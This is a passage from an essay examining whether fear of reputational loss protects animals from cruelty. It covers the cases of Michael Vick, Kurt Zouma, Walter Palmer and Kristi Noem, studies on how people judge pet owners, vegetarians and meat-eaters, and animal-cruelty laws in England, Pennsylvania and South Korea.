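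West Ham fined the player two weeks' pay before any court had ruled. The loss was real but limited, and the club wanted him to play throughout.

### Kristi Noem

Noem was governor of South Dakota when she described shooting Cricket, a 14-month-old wirehaired pointer, in her memoir *No Going Back*. By her account, the dog had ruined a pheasant hunt, killed a neighbour's chickens and tried to bite her. South Dakota News Watch quotes her as writing "I hated that dog" and "It was not a pleasant job, but it had to be done". She told the story to show that she was willing to do unpleasant jobs, so she seems to have expected it to improve her reputation.

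*The Guardian* published the passage on April 26, 2024, when many people considered her a contender to be Donald Trump's running mate (Cercone, 2024). *The Irish Times* (2024) described the backlash as bipartisan, and *Newsweek* reported that prominent members of Trump's own movement also criticized her. Their criticism is more telling than that of her opponents, who had an electoral reason to criticize her. Two days later she replied that she could understand why some people were upset about a 20-year-old story, but she still defended what she had done.

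*Kristi Noem dogged by poor polling* (Pengelly, 2024) describes a poll in which 81% of Americans disapproved of Noem's decision to shoot the dog. The polling firm worked for Democrats and called the results "Noem Puppy Murder Poll Findings", so the figure may be too high. People can also disapprove of something a politician did and still vote for her.

In July Trump chose J. D. Vance as his running mate. The story about the dog may have kept Noem off the ticket, which would be a large loss, but she had several rivals who might have beaten her anyway. In her memoir, she also claimed to have met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, a claim the publisher withdrew.

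Less than seven months after the story appeared, Trump nominated Noem as secretary of homeland security, and the Senate confirmed her in January 2025 by 59 to 34. She soon became the face of the administration's immigration policy, according to Michigan Public (2026), but Trump dismissed her in March 2026. WHYY's *Trump fires Homeland Security Secretary Noem after mounting criticism over her leadership* (2026) attributes her dismissal to her handling of immigration enforcement and disaster relief, including her response after officers shot dead two protesters in Minneapolis. It does not mention the dog among the reasons.

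Trump made Kristi Noem a special envoy instead. By October 2026 she had left that post too but still worked at the State Department, CBS News reported in *Kristi Noem no longer serving as Trump envoy*.

That month she posted a photograph of herself with a new hunting dog, and social media users urged her not to kill this one, according to a *New York Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Kristi Noem Poses with New Hunting Dog* (2026). The picture drew thousands of comments, and a Danish newspaper covered the story (Martinsen, *Tidligere Trump-minister har fået ny hund*, 2026). More than two years after people learned that she had killed a dog, they clearly still associate her with it, though she has held three government jobs in that time.

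### Outrage and refusal to deal

In all four cases, most of the condemnation came from strangers, who gave up nothing by condemning the actor, and some gained by it. Fortune (2024) reported that Tim Walz, the Democratic governor of Minnesota, responded to Noem's story by posting a picture of himself feeding ice cream to his dog, and that President Biden's re-election campaign shared a picture of Biden with a dog. Condemnation that requires no sacrifice can spread news of an act widely, but the actor loses little unless someone who has something to offer the actor then withholds it.

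The people with jobs to offer were more forgiving. The Eagles signed Vick, West Ham picked Zouma and Trump appointed Noem, all knowing what the person had done. None of these employers was likely to be treated the way the animal was. A football club needs a defender who can tackle, and may see little connection between that and how he treats his cat.

Sponsors left faster than employers did, probably because they were paying for an athlete's popularity rather than his play. Nike and Adidas used athletes to make people like their products, so an athlete whom the public hated was of little use to them. The anger of strangers can therefore cost a person sponsorship money. But a sponsor that leaves because of that anger has reason to come back once it fades, as Nike did with Vick after four years.

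Strangers can also put pressure on those who keep dealing with someone who has mistreated an animal. After West Ham picked Zouma, the insurer Vitality suspended its sponsorship of the club. If enough sponsors had done the same, keeping him might have cost West Ham more than he was worth. Most sponsors stayed, and the club kept him.

### Whether useful people recover sooner

Zouma's brother Yoan, who filmed the video, played for Dagenham & Redbridge in the fifth tier of English football. His club suspended him while the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, investigated. Zouma himself, who had kicked the cat, played the next day. Clubs may tolerate more from players who are hard to replace, or these two clubs may simply have had different standards.

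The timing of Vick's recovery also suggests that his playing mattered more than his remorse. The Eagles hired him cheaply as a reserve in 2009, and he got his large contract and his Nike deal only after he had played very well. His remorse may have helped, since he spent those two years speaking against dogfighting with the Humane Society of the United States. But a team would be very unlikely to offer a mediocre quarterback up to $100 million because he had shown remorse.

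Remorse does not seem to have been necessary for continuing a career. Noem defended shooting her dog and still joined the cabinet, and Palmer expressed regret only about having killed a well-known lion. An apology may make it easier for an employer to justify keeping someone it already wants, but these cases cannot show whether it would save the job of someone the employer was willing to lose.

A person's usefulness doesn't fully explain these outcomes either. Palmer was back at work within weeks, even though Minneapolis has plenty of other dentists. Unlike most people, he owned the practice where he worked, so nobody could dismiss him.

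### Exposure and the choice of victim

Zouma could not deny what the video showed, while Vick lied until his associates began to plead guilty. Vick still lost far more, because his offence was worse and led to a conviction. He had organised dogfights for years, and the conviction stopped him from playing.

Exposure was also slow or accidental. Vick's ring operated for about six years before police came across it while looking for drugs. Noem's shooting went unreported for two decades and might never have been reported if she had not written about it. For Vick, who tried to hide the ring, the chance of exposure (*p* in the deterrence condition) may have seemed low in any given year.

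The other three seem to have misjudged how people would react. Noem published her story herself, Zouma's brother posted the video, and Palmer believed his hunt was lawful. A loss deters people only if they expect it, so *p* and *L* have to be the actor's own estimates, and someone who thinks an act is normal may expect no loss at all.

The public also cared much more about some animals than others. According to Fortune, Noem wrote that she also killed a goat because it was mean and chased her children. Yet people remember her for killing the dog, and the pollsters named their survey after the "puppy". Cecil had a name and a following, while other lions that trophy hunters shot the same year didn't make the news. Dogs, cats and Cecil are among the animals people like best, so these cases probably overstate how much a person would suffer for harming an average animal.

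### The cases that never make the news

Journalists covered these four people because the public was furious with them, so the cases cannot show how often cruelty leads to outrage. The cases also leave out anyone who was tempted to hurt an animal but held back for fear of what others would think, so reputation may deter more cruelty than they suggest. People whose careers end after a scandal tend to drop out of the news, while those who return get written about again, which makes recovery look more common than it is.

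Ordinary people could fare better or worse than famous ones. A warehouse worker who kicks his dog will probably never appear on television, and his employer may never hear of it. But if a video spreads, he has no fans or rare skill to protect him and perhaps no savings, and his employer can replace him within a week. His neighbours will also still see him every day, and they may be less forgiving than a football club that needs a player for its next match.

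## Whether kindness to animals earns trust

People may be kind to animals partly to gain a good name. Someone who takes in a stray dog might hope that a neighbour will hear about it and be more willing to lend him money. But kindness may not improve a reputation as much as cruelty damages it. Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020), in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, describe it as a robust finding that immoral acts reveal more about a person than moral ones. It takes more good acts to make someone seem good than bad acts to make them seem bad.

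Kindness to pets is also too common to reveal much. Pets are good company, so even a selfish man has a reason to treat his dog well. Suppose that half the people in a town are trustworthy, and that 80% of the trustworthy and 70% of the rest are kind to pets. Observers who learn that a man is kind to his dog should then raise their estimate of the chance that he is trustworthy from 50% to only about 53%.

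Now suppose that 4% of trustworthy people and 1% of the rest would spend their savings on surgery for an injured stray. Trustworthy people are then four times as likely to do it, so seeing someone do it raises the chance that they are trustworthy from 50% to 80%. Selfish people are less likely to spend the money because the stray can never repay it. The size of the bill matters only because it deters them more than it deters trustworthy people. A millionaire who pays the same bill gives up little, so observers learn less about him.

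People seem to give more credit for sacrifice. Erlandsson and colleagues asked 459 Americans to rate various helpers on a scale from −2 to +5, including a doctor who volunteered in poor areas of Rio de Janeiro. The doctor averaged 4.21 if she shared the local hardships and 3.35 if she lived in luxury when off duty. Saving 40 lives a year instead of 5 raised her average only from 3.62 to 3.92. Among 143 people at a Swedish university, hardship made less difference.

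The doctor's patients were people, but if observers judge animal rescuers the same way, someone who sits up all night with a sick horse will get more credit than someone who gives a large sum to a sanctuary, even if the donation saves more horses.

### People with dogs and cats

Strangers are noticeably nicer to people who have a dog with them. Guéguen and Ciccotti (2008), in *Domestic Dogs as Facilitators in Social Interaction*, ran four experiments in public places. Their assistants, with or without a dog, asked passers-by for money, dropped coins on the ground or asked young women for their phone numbers. The dog helped every time. Women gave their numbers to 28.3% of the men's requests when the dog was there and 9.2% when it was not, according to Kogan and Volsche (2020), in *Not the Cat’s Meow?*

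A dog can also make people more willing to confide in someone. *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions*, a 2012 review, describes a study by Schneider and Harley in which students watched videos of two psychotherapists, each filmed once with a dog and once without. The students were more willing to tell a therapist personal things when the video included the dog, especially if they initially had a low opinion of psychotherapists.

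None of this shows that people were rewarding kindness. Passers-by did not see the man do anything for his dog except take it out. A friendly dog may put strangers in a good mood or give them something to talk about, and someone who gives money to a beggar with a dog may want to help feed the dog. A man who treated his own dog badly could probably get the same benefit by borrowing a friend's.

*Dog ownership increases attractiveness and attenuates perceptions of short-term mating strategy* used written descriptions of men, so the women in the study never met a dog and could not be charmed by one. They read about either a "dad", who was inclined to commit to a partner, or a "cad", who preferred brief affairs, and some descriptions mentioned that the man owned a dog. Owning a dog made both kinds of men more attractive as long-term partners. It helped the cads because it made them seem less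 interested in brief affairs, so the women were drawing a conclusion about the man's character.

The women may also have inferred that the man had a steady income and a settled life, since a dog takes money and time. They knew only that he had a dog, so they had to assume that he looked after it.

Cats provide a useful check, because a man can be just as kind to a cat. Kogan and Volsche showed American women aged 18 to 24 photographs of a man alone and with a cat on his lap, using one man for 708 of the women and another for 680. The women thought the men were more agreeable with the cat, but also more neurotic and less masculine, and on the whole they were less keen to date them.

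The effect on dating was small. About half the women rated the first man equally desirable as a long-term partner with and without the cat. Of those whose ratings differed, 63% preferred him without it. For the second man the figure was 52%, which could easily be chance. Women who called themselves cat people tended to prefer the photograph with the cat. Observers can therefore take an animal as a sign of gentleness and still not want the man, if they are not looking for gentleness or if the animal also suggests something they dislike.

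A survey of single pet owners on the dating site Match.com comes closer to asking about conduct. According to National Geographic (2016), 1,210 of about 2,300 people responded, and one question was whether they would judge a date by how the date reacted to their pets. UNLV's *It's raining dogs, hallelujah, cats not so much* reports that women were more discriminating about this than men, and that dogs seemed a better measure than cats of how well someone would care for others.

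The National Geographic article especially congratulates single men with adopted dogs. Adopting a dog from a shelter should reveal a little more about someone than buying a puppy, but this is weak evidence that people trust rescuers more. Everyone in the survey owned a pet, and they described their own preferences, which may not match whom they actually date. Pet owners also have a practical reason to care how a date reacts to their pet, since a partner who dislikes the dog will have to live with it.

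Pet owners may have slightly warmer attitudes towards other people. *Exploring the role of our contacts with pets in broadening concerns* (Amiot, Gagné and Bastian, 2023) reports a Canadian survey in which 619 pet owners expressed warmer attitudes than 450 people without pets towards human groups they did not belong to. Because the survey questioned each person only once, it cannot show whether pets make people warmer or warm people get pets. Someone deciding whether to trust pet owners does not need to know which is true, but does need evidence that owners also behave better, and don't just describe themselves more favourably.

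### Vegetarians and vegans

Refusing meat should earn more credit than keeping a dog, because it is inconvenient, people have to keep doing it, and it is meant to help animals they will never meet. Ruby and Heine (2011) found that people considered vegetarians more virtuous than meat-eaters, but less masculine. Many meat-eaters also find vegetarians irritating.

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, and most of the negative words described personality, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". Yet the same students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than meat-eaters, at 0.53 against 0.21 on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral).

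The students guessed that vegetarians would rate themselves at 2.02 and meat-eaters at −0.87, a gap nine times as large as the one in the students' own ratings. They rated their own morality at 1.60 but thought that a vegetarian who saw what they ate would rate it at −0.47. Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior tended to choose more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

That correlation could mean that people who already dislike vegetarians imagine them to be smug. Minson and Monin therefore ran an experiment in which 255 other meat-eating students rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and conceit. Some were asked to consider how vegetarians would judge their morality before giving the ratings, and the rest were asked afterwards. Those asked first gave harsher ratings (*d* ≈ 0.33). They had been told nothing new about vegetarians, so the thought of being judged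 must have caused this fairly small difference. They were also, if anything, a little less supportive of eating meat than the others, so people may resent a critic and still move slightly towards the critic's view.

The expectation has some basis. *Ideological resistance to veg∗n advocacy* (2022), a review of research on vegetarians and vegans, suggests that they may look down on meat-eaters more than meat-eaters look down on them. It also reports that people see vegetarians and vegans as moral and committed.

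Vegans, who avoid eggs and dairy as well as meat, give up more than vegetarians, and people speak worse of them. In *Spontaneous verbal descriptions of vegans, non-vegan vegetarians, and omnivores* (2023), negative words made up 22% of the descriptions of vegans, 7% of those of vegetarians and 5% of those of people who eat everything. Participants also mentioned animal rights more often when describing vegans. This fits Minson and Monin's explanation, because a stronger moral motive implies stronger criticism of people who don't share it. But people may also speak worse of vegans because they are harder to cook for, or because any strict diet seems odd. Vegetarians drew the largest share of positive words, which suggests that a moderate sacrifice can earn more goodwill than a large one.

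This resentment limits how far reputation can encourage kindness to animals. Being good to a dog implies no criticism of neighbours who are good to their own dogs, but refusing bacon for the pig's sake implies that neighbours who eat meat are doing something wrong, when most of them do so without being blamed. Kindness will therefore earn the least trust where the observers themselves benefit from the harm. It may still earn some, since the students complained that vegetarians were preachy and annoying, and a person can be both and still be trustworthy.

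### Putting an animal before a person

Kindness to animals can also worry observers if they suspect that it comes at the expense of people. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) found that almost all adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs. According to *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, people think that humans deserve greater moral protection even when the animals have higher cognitive capacities. Someone who puts an animal before a person therefore breaks a widely shared rule.

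Many people make an exception for their own pets. *Choosing between the emotional dog and the rational pal* asked 573 people whether they would save a pet or a human from imminent death. They were more likely to save the pet if it was their own, and less likely if the human was close to them. HuffPost reported that about 45% of women would let a foreign tourist die to save their own dog. More than half of those who chose the dog said they loved their pet, and about a quarter said the tourist should have had the sense to get out of the way. The scientist Robert Sapolsky found these answers troubling, and took them as proof of how easily people dehumanise those who are different.

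Sapolsky was judging people who put an animal first, but the participants were only making their own choices. The closest experimental evidence on how observers judge such a choice comes from *The costs of being consequentialist*, which involved no animals. Its participants read about someone who helped either a family member or a larger number of strangers. They thought the person who helped the family member was much more loyal (*d* = 1.61), warmer (*d* = 0.81) and somewhat more trustworthy (*d* = 0.37), but no more moral (*d* = 0.02).

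If people count a pet as family, a man who saves his own dog before a stranger may likewise seem loyal, even to observers who think he chose wrongly. Leaving his money to a donkey sanctuary while his brother was losing his home would not show the same loyalty. People who expect to depend on someone want to know whether he will put them first, and generosity to animals he has no tie to could make them doubt it.

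How often this doubt arises may depend on whether anyone presents animals and people as competing for concern. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* summarises two studies in which participants looked at photographs of people and koalas. When they had to choose whose feelings to imagine, they chose the koala in 33% of trials. When they saw one photograph at a time and could either imagine the subject's feelings or describe its appearance, they chose to imagine feelings about half the time for koalas and 42% of the time for people. A woman who runs a cat shelter rarely has to choose between a cat and a child, and her neighbours may never think of the children she could have helped instead.

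### Kindness in front of an audience

People who expect to gain from seeming kind have a reason to advertise it. *Dependents as Signals of Mate Value* (Zinck, Weir and Fisher, 2021) examined the dating profiles of 450 men in Nova Scotia. Among men who wanted a long-term relationship, 84% showed or mentioned a child or pet, compared with 54% of men who wanted something casual. Dogs accounted for much of the difference. However, men who want to settle down may be more likely to own a dog, and we can't tell from the profiles whether the difference comes from owning dogs or from choosing to show them.

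Observers do not always mind such advertising. Erlandsson and colleagues described a woman who received a thank-you letter for a donation and either hung it outside her office or put it in a drawer. Swedish participants liked her better if she put it in a drawer, by 1.83 to 1.31 on a scale from −4 to +4. Americans, using the −2 to +5 scale, liked her about equally either way (2.86 and 2.90).

A selfish motive matters far more than an audience. The Americans gave a rating of 3.53 to a man who volunteered at a soup kitchen to help his community, but 1.99 to one who did so because a girl he liked worked there. A man who volunteered ten hours a week for the girl's sake was rated lower than one who volunteered two hours a week for the community's. The man with the selfish motive still got some credit for helping, since his rating was well above zero.

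A person who is trusted for being kind to animals may deserve that trust. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested whether people who help in front of others are more trustworthy. Some participants learned that a stranger might receive an unfair share of 50 cents, and could spend their own money to help the stranger. Later, a bystander could entrust up to 30 cents to one of these helpers. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the helper decided how much to give back.

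People gave more when they knew that the bystander would find out. Bystanders still preferred the bigger givers and entrusted more money to them, and this trust was justified, because the bigger givers returned a larger share. In another version, participants could pay to punish the unfair person instead. Bystanders also placed more trust in those who punished more heavily, but their preference for generous helpers was stronger. If the same is true of cruelty to animals, people who take in a beaten dog should gain more trust than those who denounce the man who beat it.

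The helpers in this experiment gave away real money, whereas a politician who poses with a dog gives up almost nothing. Any rival can do the same, as several Democrats did after Noem's story came out, so voters can learn little from the photograph about whether a politician is kind or callous. It may still win votes by making people smile, much as a dog in the street makes strangers friendlier.

A company that promises better conditions for its hens is in a different position, because keeping the promise costs money. Customers may give it little moral credit if they think it expects to profit. Erlandsson and colleagues cite research in which observers sometimes thought a strategy good for both business and the environment was no more moral than one good only for business. But a public promise also gives the company more to lose, since people who learned it had broken its word could distrust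 it as a hypocrite, like the animal rights leader who went hunting. A promise is easy to make, so observers learn more about the company by seeing whether it still pays for the larger cages in a year when it is losing money.

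## Harm to animals that costs no reputation

Michael Vick admitted helping to kill six to eight dogs, and some people never forgave him. People have far more animals killed for food, and hardly anyone thinks worse of them for it. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts the number of land animals slaughtered for food in 2024 at 87,896,729,120. That is nearly eleven for each person alive, so somebody who eats an average share of the world's meat pays for more deaths every year than Vick admitted to. The deaths are not equivalent, since Vick's methods included drowning and hanging, and most of the eleven animals are chickens.

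Socially accepted harm to animals is the main counterexample to the third premise, that observers' reactions hurt an actor enough to protect the weak. The actor's loss from those reactions (*L* in the deterrence condition) is close to zero, so even a tiny gain makes the harm worthwhile to the actor, however many people know about it. For example, a shopper can save a little money by buying the cheapest chicken without risking their reputation among the neighbours.

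### How many animals, and how they live

The number of land animals slaughtered rose by about 1.85% in 2024, roughly twice as fast as the human population. Chickens make up most of the total. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) calculates that people killed about 202 million chickens a day in 2021. Ducks come second, at 4.2 billion a year, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

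These figures leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills, as well as fish, which the FAO counts by weight. People kill about 77 billion farmed fish a year by one estimate, and nearly twice as many by another.

The best estimate of how many of these animals live in intensive farms comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (last updated in 2019), Anthis and Anthis put the share at 74% of the farmed land animals alive at any one time and nearly all farmed fish. They warn that the land animal figure relies heavily on an older source with unclear methods. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) still considers three-quarters reasonable, because the share in the United States is about 99% and most other countries farm less intensively.

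Factory farms have no agreed definition. The American figure counts farms that confine animals for at least 45 days a year and keep more than a certain number of them, whatever the size of the barn. The 74% is a share of the animals alive on a given day. The share of animals killed in a year is probably higher, because chickens are especially likely to live in intensive farms. Most of those chickens live less than two months, so a farm can raise several flocks in the time it takes to raise one cow.

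### When nearly everyone takes part

Observers learn almost nothing about a person from an act that almost everyone commits. In the illustrative town where 5% of people are violent, suppose that 98% of the violent people and 95% of the others eat meat. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so learning that a man eats meat should raise an observer's estimate that he is violent from 5% to just under 5.2%. The observer can reasonably ignore the man's diet when judging whether he is violent, even if meat-eating causes more suffering than all the violence in the town.

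This explains why eating meat doesn't damage a person's reputation better than it explains why farming animals doesn't. Only a small minority of people in rich countries raise or kill pigs for a living, so the work is unusual enough to reveal something about the people who do it. But most of them presumably need the income, and their jobs exist because so many other people want to buy meat.

If an accepted harm became rare, taking part in it might reveal more about a person, depending on who still did it. Few people in South Korea now eat dog meat, and AsiaOne's *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026) describes the remaining customers at a well-known market as overwhelmingly elderly, so ordering dog stew there is a better indication of a person's age than of how they treat people.

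### Harm at a distance

A man who beats his dog does it himself, and his neighbours may hear it. A shopper who buys pork pays a supermarket, which pays a meat company, which pays a farmer. The shopper never sees the pig, and everyone in the chain can say that somebody else decided how it would live.

People who disapprove of common farming practices therefore have no obvious person to blame. Faunalytics reports that the vast majority of Americans in its survey found most of these practices unacceptable. Yet most of them buy the products. Someone who objects to cages for hens would have to trace a neighbour's eggs back to a particular farm before blaming the neighbour, and may buy eggs from caged hens too.

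Producers also have reasons to keep the details private. The Humane League, which campaigns against intensive farming, criticizes "ag-gag" laws in *Eight Factory Farming Facts You Need to Know*. These laws make undercover investigations on farms a crime, which lowers *p*, the chance that observers learn of a harm. The industry evidently expects some people to react to footage from farms, since the laws would otherwise be pointless.

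Even a small reminder can make meat-eaters uncomfortable. *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?*, a review of attempts to change people's diets, found that researchers mostly create this discomfort by reminding people that meat comes from an animal, for example by showing a picture of the animal next to the dish. But distance from the animal cannot fully explain why adults can eat meat without discomfort, because they know where it comes from. Distance may matter more for children. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes a theory that young children feel little conflict about meat because they do not understand how people produce it, and that they learn to justify eating it as they find out more.

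### Need and enjoyment

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that meat-eaters commonly defend eating meat as "nice", "necessary", "normal" and "natural". Calling it necessary probably protects a person's reputation the most. If someone has to harm an animal to eat, the harm reveals little about what they would do if they had a choice.

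Supporters of animal research rely on the same excuse. Faunalytics' *Moral Values And Animal Research* summarises a study which found that people's approval of experiments depended on whether they thought the research would benefit humans and the suffering was necessary. Their general moral intuitions had little influence.

For most people in rich countries, though, meat is not necessary, and calling it "nice" concedes that they eat it partly for pleasure. A diner enjoys the taste and would enjoy it just as much if the animal had never suffered, while a spectator at a dogfight enjoys the fight itself. Observers reasonably find the spectator more alarming. But someone who ignores suffering because dinner tastes good is at least indifferent to it, and indifference could also be dangerous to anyone whose interests got in the way.

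Farmers and their customers often point out that slaughter is quick. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) asked 149 North Americans to compare two people who target animals for fun. One shoots them dead painlessly, and the other tortures them for a while and lets them go. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average answer was 3.00 for animal victims and 4.53 for human victims. In a second study, students thought torture was worse overall for both kinds of victim, but more clearly so for animals.

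People therefore seem to mind an animal's pain more than its death. By that standard, an intensive farm should trouble them more than a slaughterhouse, since a pig spends months in a shed and only a short time being killed. Quick slaughter addresses only the lesser concern, yet people still do not shun the farmer.

### Observers who eat the meat

Someone who condemned a neighbour for buying factory-farmed chicken would usually have to condemn himself too. The students Minson and Monin studied seem to have recognised this. They disliked vegetarians partly because they expected vegetarians to judge them.

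Eating meat can change how people judge animals. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. The researchers chose who ate what, so the difference cannot come from callous people preferring beef.

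The argument from reputation depends on observers who gain nothing from the harm. Neighbours can freely judge a man who beats his horse because the beating doesn't benefit them. But when a farmer crams hens into cages, the observers best placed to punish him are his customers, who get cheaper eggs as a result.

Groups can reward their members for defending harm to animals. *At what line does poor horsemanship cross the line to abuse*, a study of social media arguments about incidents in horse sport, suggests that people adjust their moral concerns to match their group's and to protect their moral reputation within it. The researchers propose that this may help explain why some people trivialise or justify whip use. If they are right, a rider who criticised whipping might lose more standing among other riders than one who used a whip.

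### Denying that food animals have minds

People who like animals and also eat them can reduce the conflict by deciding that the animals they eat do not think or feel much. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea in three studies at an Australian university.

In the first, students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear and memory, and said how willing they would be to eat each one. The more mind they attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought it was to do so (0.80). People may prefer eating prawns to eating gorillas because they think, perhaps correctly, that prawns have less of a mind, so this result doesn't show that appetite distorts people's views of animals.

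In the second study, 66 meat-eating students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field and read that it would go to another paddock and eat grass. Later they saw the other animal and read that it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. They attributed less mind to the animal bound for slaughter, rating it 4.08 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.30 for the grazing animal (*d* = 0.40).

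After publishing their plans, Jacobs and colleagues repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters. The correlation between mind and edibility was almost the same, at −0.45. The animal's fate again made a difference, but a slightly smaller one (*d* = 0.30).

Both teams always described the grazing animal first, so some of the drop could have come from the order of the questions. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order in their first study and still found a drop. They appear to have calculated *d* differently from the replication, dividing by the spread of the ratings rather than the spread of the changes in each person's ratings. The average ratings are therefore easier to compare than their *d* of 0.15 and the replication's, which is about twice as large.

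| Study | Participants | Animal left to graze | Animal going to slaughter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, with a picture of slaughter | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, with slaughter only described | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

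The drop is fairly consistent except in the last row, where it is too small to distinguish from chance. A description alone may be too mild to make people uncomfortable, though it was enough in the replication. Tan and colleagues also asked about cows or pigs in general, and people may find it easier to deny the mind of one animal that will be killed than to change their opinion of a species.

The third study by Bastian and colleagues gives the best evidence of a motive. Students wrote an essay about how beef or lamb reaches the supermarket, after learning that they would soon taste either that meat or an apple. The average rating of the animal's mind fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting an apple, from 4.40 to 4.38. Both groups had thought about the same facts, so the prospect of eating the animal must have made the difference. But the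 study had only 120 participants, and Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it.

This kind of denial is real but small. Even the Americans who had just read about the abattoir rated the animal's mind at 4.66, above the middle of the scale. They still thought it could feel a good deal, so denial only partly explains why they didn't condemn its killers. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly resolve this conflict may settle into a lower view of the animals they eat. An experiment that measures change over a few minutes would miss most of that effect.

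The same thing seems to happen with laboratory animals, of which people use about 190 million a year by one estimate. Vezirian, Bastian and Bègue-Shankland found that people attribute less mental capacity to animals when they categorise them as laboratory subjects, according to Te Protejo's *Study Reveals How People Perceive Laboratory Animals Compared to Other Species*. The Conversation's *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals* explains that this makes it easier to justify experimenting on them.

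An observer who thinks the victim felt little will see little cruelty in the actor. Reputation can protect the weak only if observers recognise that the weak can suffer, and observers are less likely to recognise this when they profit from the suffering.

### A cruelty law that exempts farming

Legislators often draw the same line between cruelty and accepted harm. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to beat, overload or otherwise ill-treat an animal, and it toughened the penalties in 2017 with a law named after Libre, a neglected Boston terrier puppy. But section 5560 of the criminal code exempts anything done in a "normal agricultural operation" from the main cruelty offences. The code defines such an operation by what farmers do "year after year" to produce livestock and prepare it for market.

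The definition leaves out how much a practice hurts. If one farmer invented a painful way of confining pigs, a prosecutor could argue that it was not normal. Once most farmers had adopted it, that argument would fail, although far more pigs would be suffering. Like reputation, the exemption therefore depends on what other people in the same position are doing.

The exemption also affects what observers learn. If a court convicts a man of starving his dog, the local newspaper may report it, and his neighbours can read that the court considered him cruel. A farmer whose practices are lawful isn't convicted for them, so his neighbours have no such report to read.

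### Baiting sports and the 1822 Act

What counts as cruelty rather than accepted harm can change over time. In sixteenth-century England, setting dogs on a chained bear or bull was respectable entertainment, and Elizabeth I took foreign ambassadors to watch it. By 1800 most gentlemen had lost interest, and reformers in Parliament tried to ban bull-baiting. The House of Commons rejected their first bill by two votes. William Windham, a leading opponent of the ban, objected that rich men who hunted for pleasure wanted to take away the amusements of the poor.

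In 1822 Parliament passed Martin's Act, named after the Irish MP Richard Martin. It allowed magistrates to fine anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treated horses, sheep and various kinds of cattle. This wording left farmers free to work and slaughter these animals as usual. Judges decided that the Act did not cover bulls, so bull-baiting remained legal until another Act banned it in 1835. Hunting foxes with packs of hounds remained legal in England for another 170 years, which gives Windham's complaint some support.

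Baiting had lost its respectability among the people who made the laws decades before they banned it. It is less clear that they objected mainly to the bull's pain. They may have disliked the rowdy crowds, or looked down on the sport because poor people enjoyed it. The baiters' bad reputation helped bulls whatever its cause, but foxes hunted by gentlemen got no such help because fox hunting was respectable.

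People who still enjoyed such sports stopped only when the law forced them to. Stamford, in Lincolnshire, held an annual bull-running, in which a crowd chased a bull through the streets. It continued for several years after the 1835 Act, until the authorities sent in soldiers and police and made the town pay for them. The disapproval of reformers in London had not stopped the townspeople, because they did not depend on those reformers for work, credit or company.

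### South Korea's dog farms

South Korea's parliament voted in January 2024 to ban breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for meat. The ban takes full effect on February 7, 2027, after a three-year grace period. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that 198 of the 1,537 registered farms were still operating on September 21, 2026. The number of dogs on the farms had fallen from 468,000 in August 2024 to about 7,600.

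Public opinion had changed well before the vote. AsiaOne reports that in a survey released just before it, nearly 95% of 2,000 respondents said they had not eaten dog meat in the previous year, and more than 80% supported a ban. Teo (2026), in *South Korea's dog meat restaurants face their final 'dog days'*, attributes the shift to more people keeping dogs as companions. The Straits Times' *Where are they?* (2026) also says the dish fell out of favour as younger Koreans began keeping dogs as pets.

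So attitudes changed first, and the law followed. It is harder to say how much of that change was due to reputation. People who live with a dog may stop eating dogs out of sympathy, not concern for what others think. But some Koreans did worry about how others saw them. A restaurant owner who had spent 37 years in the dog-meat trade told AsiaOne that ending it was right, given the country's global image and changing attitudes. Foreign disapproval had been less helpful before the 1988 Seoul Olympics, when it led the authorities to make dog-meat restaurants move away from the main streets. This made visitors less likely to see the restaurants but did little for the dogs.

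Reputation may have helped change attitudes toward dog meat, but it did not end the trade. Few people were still eating dog meat by 2024, but they were enough to support farms holding almost half a million dogs. Those farms closed quickly after the South Korean government set a deadline and offered compensation. Anyone who slaughters a dog for food after the deadline faces up to three years in prison, according to 蕃新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report found no mention of penalties for people who eat dog meat.

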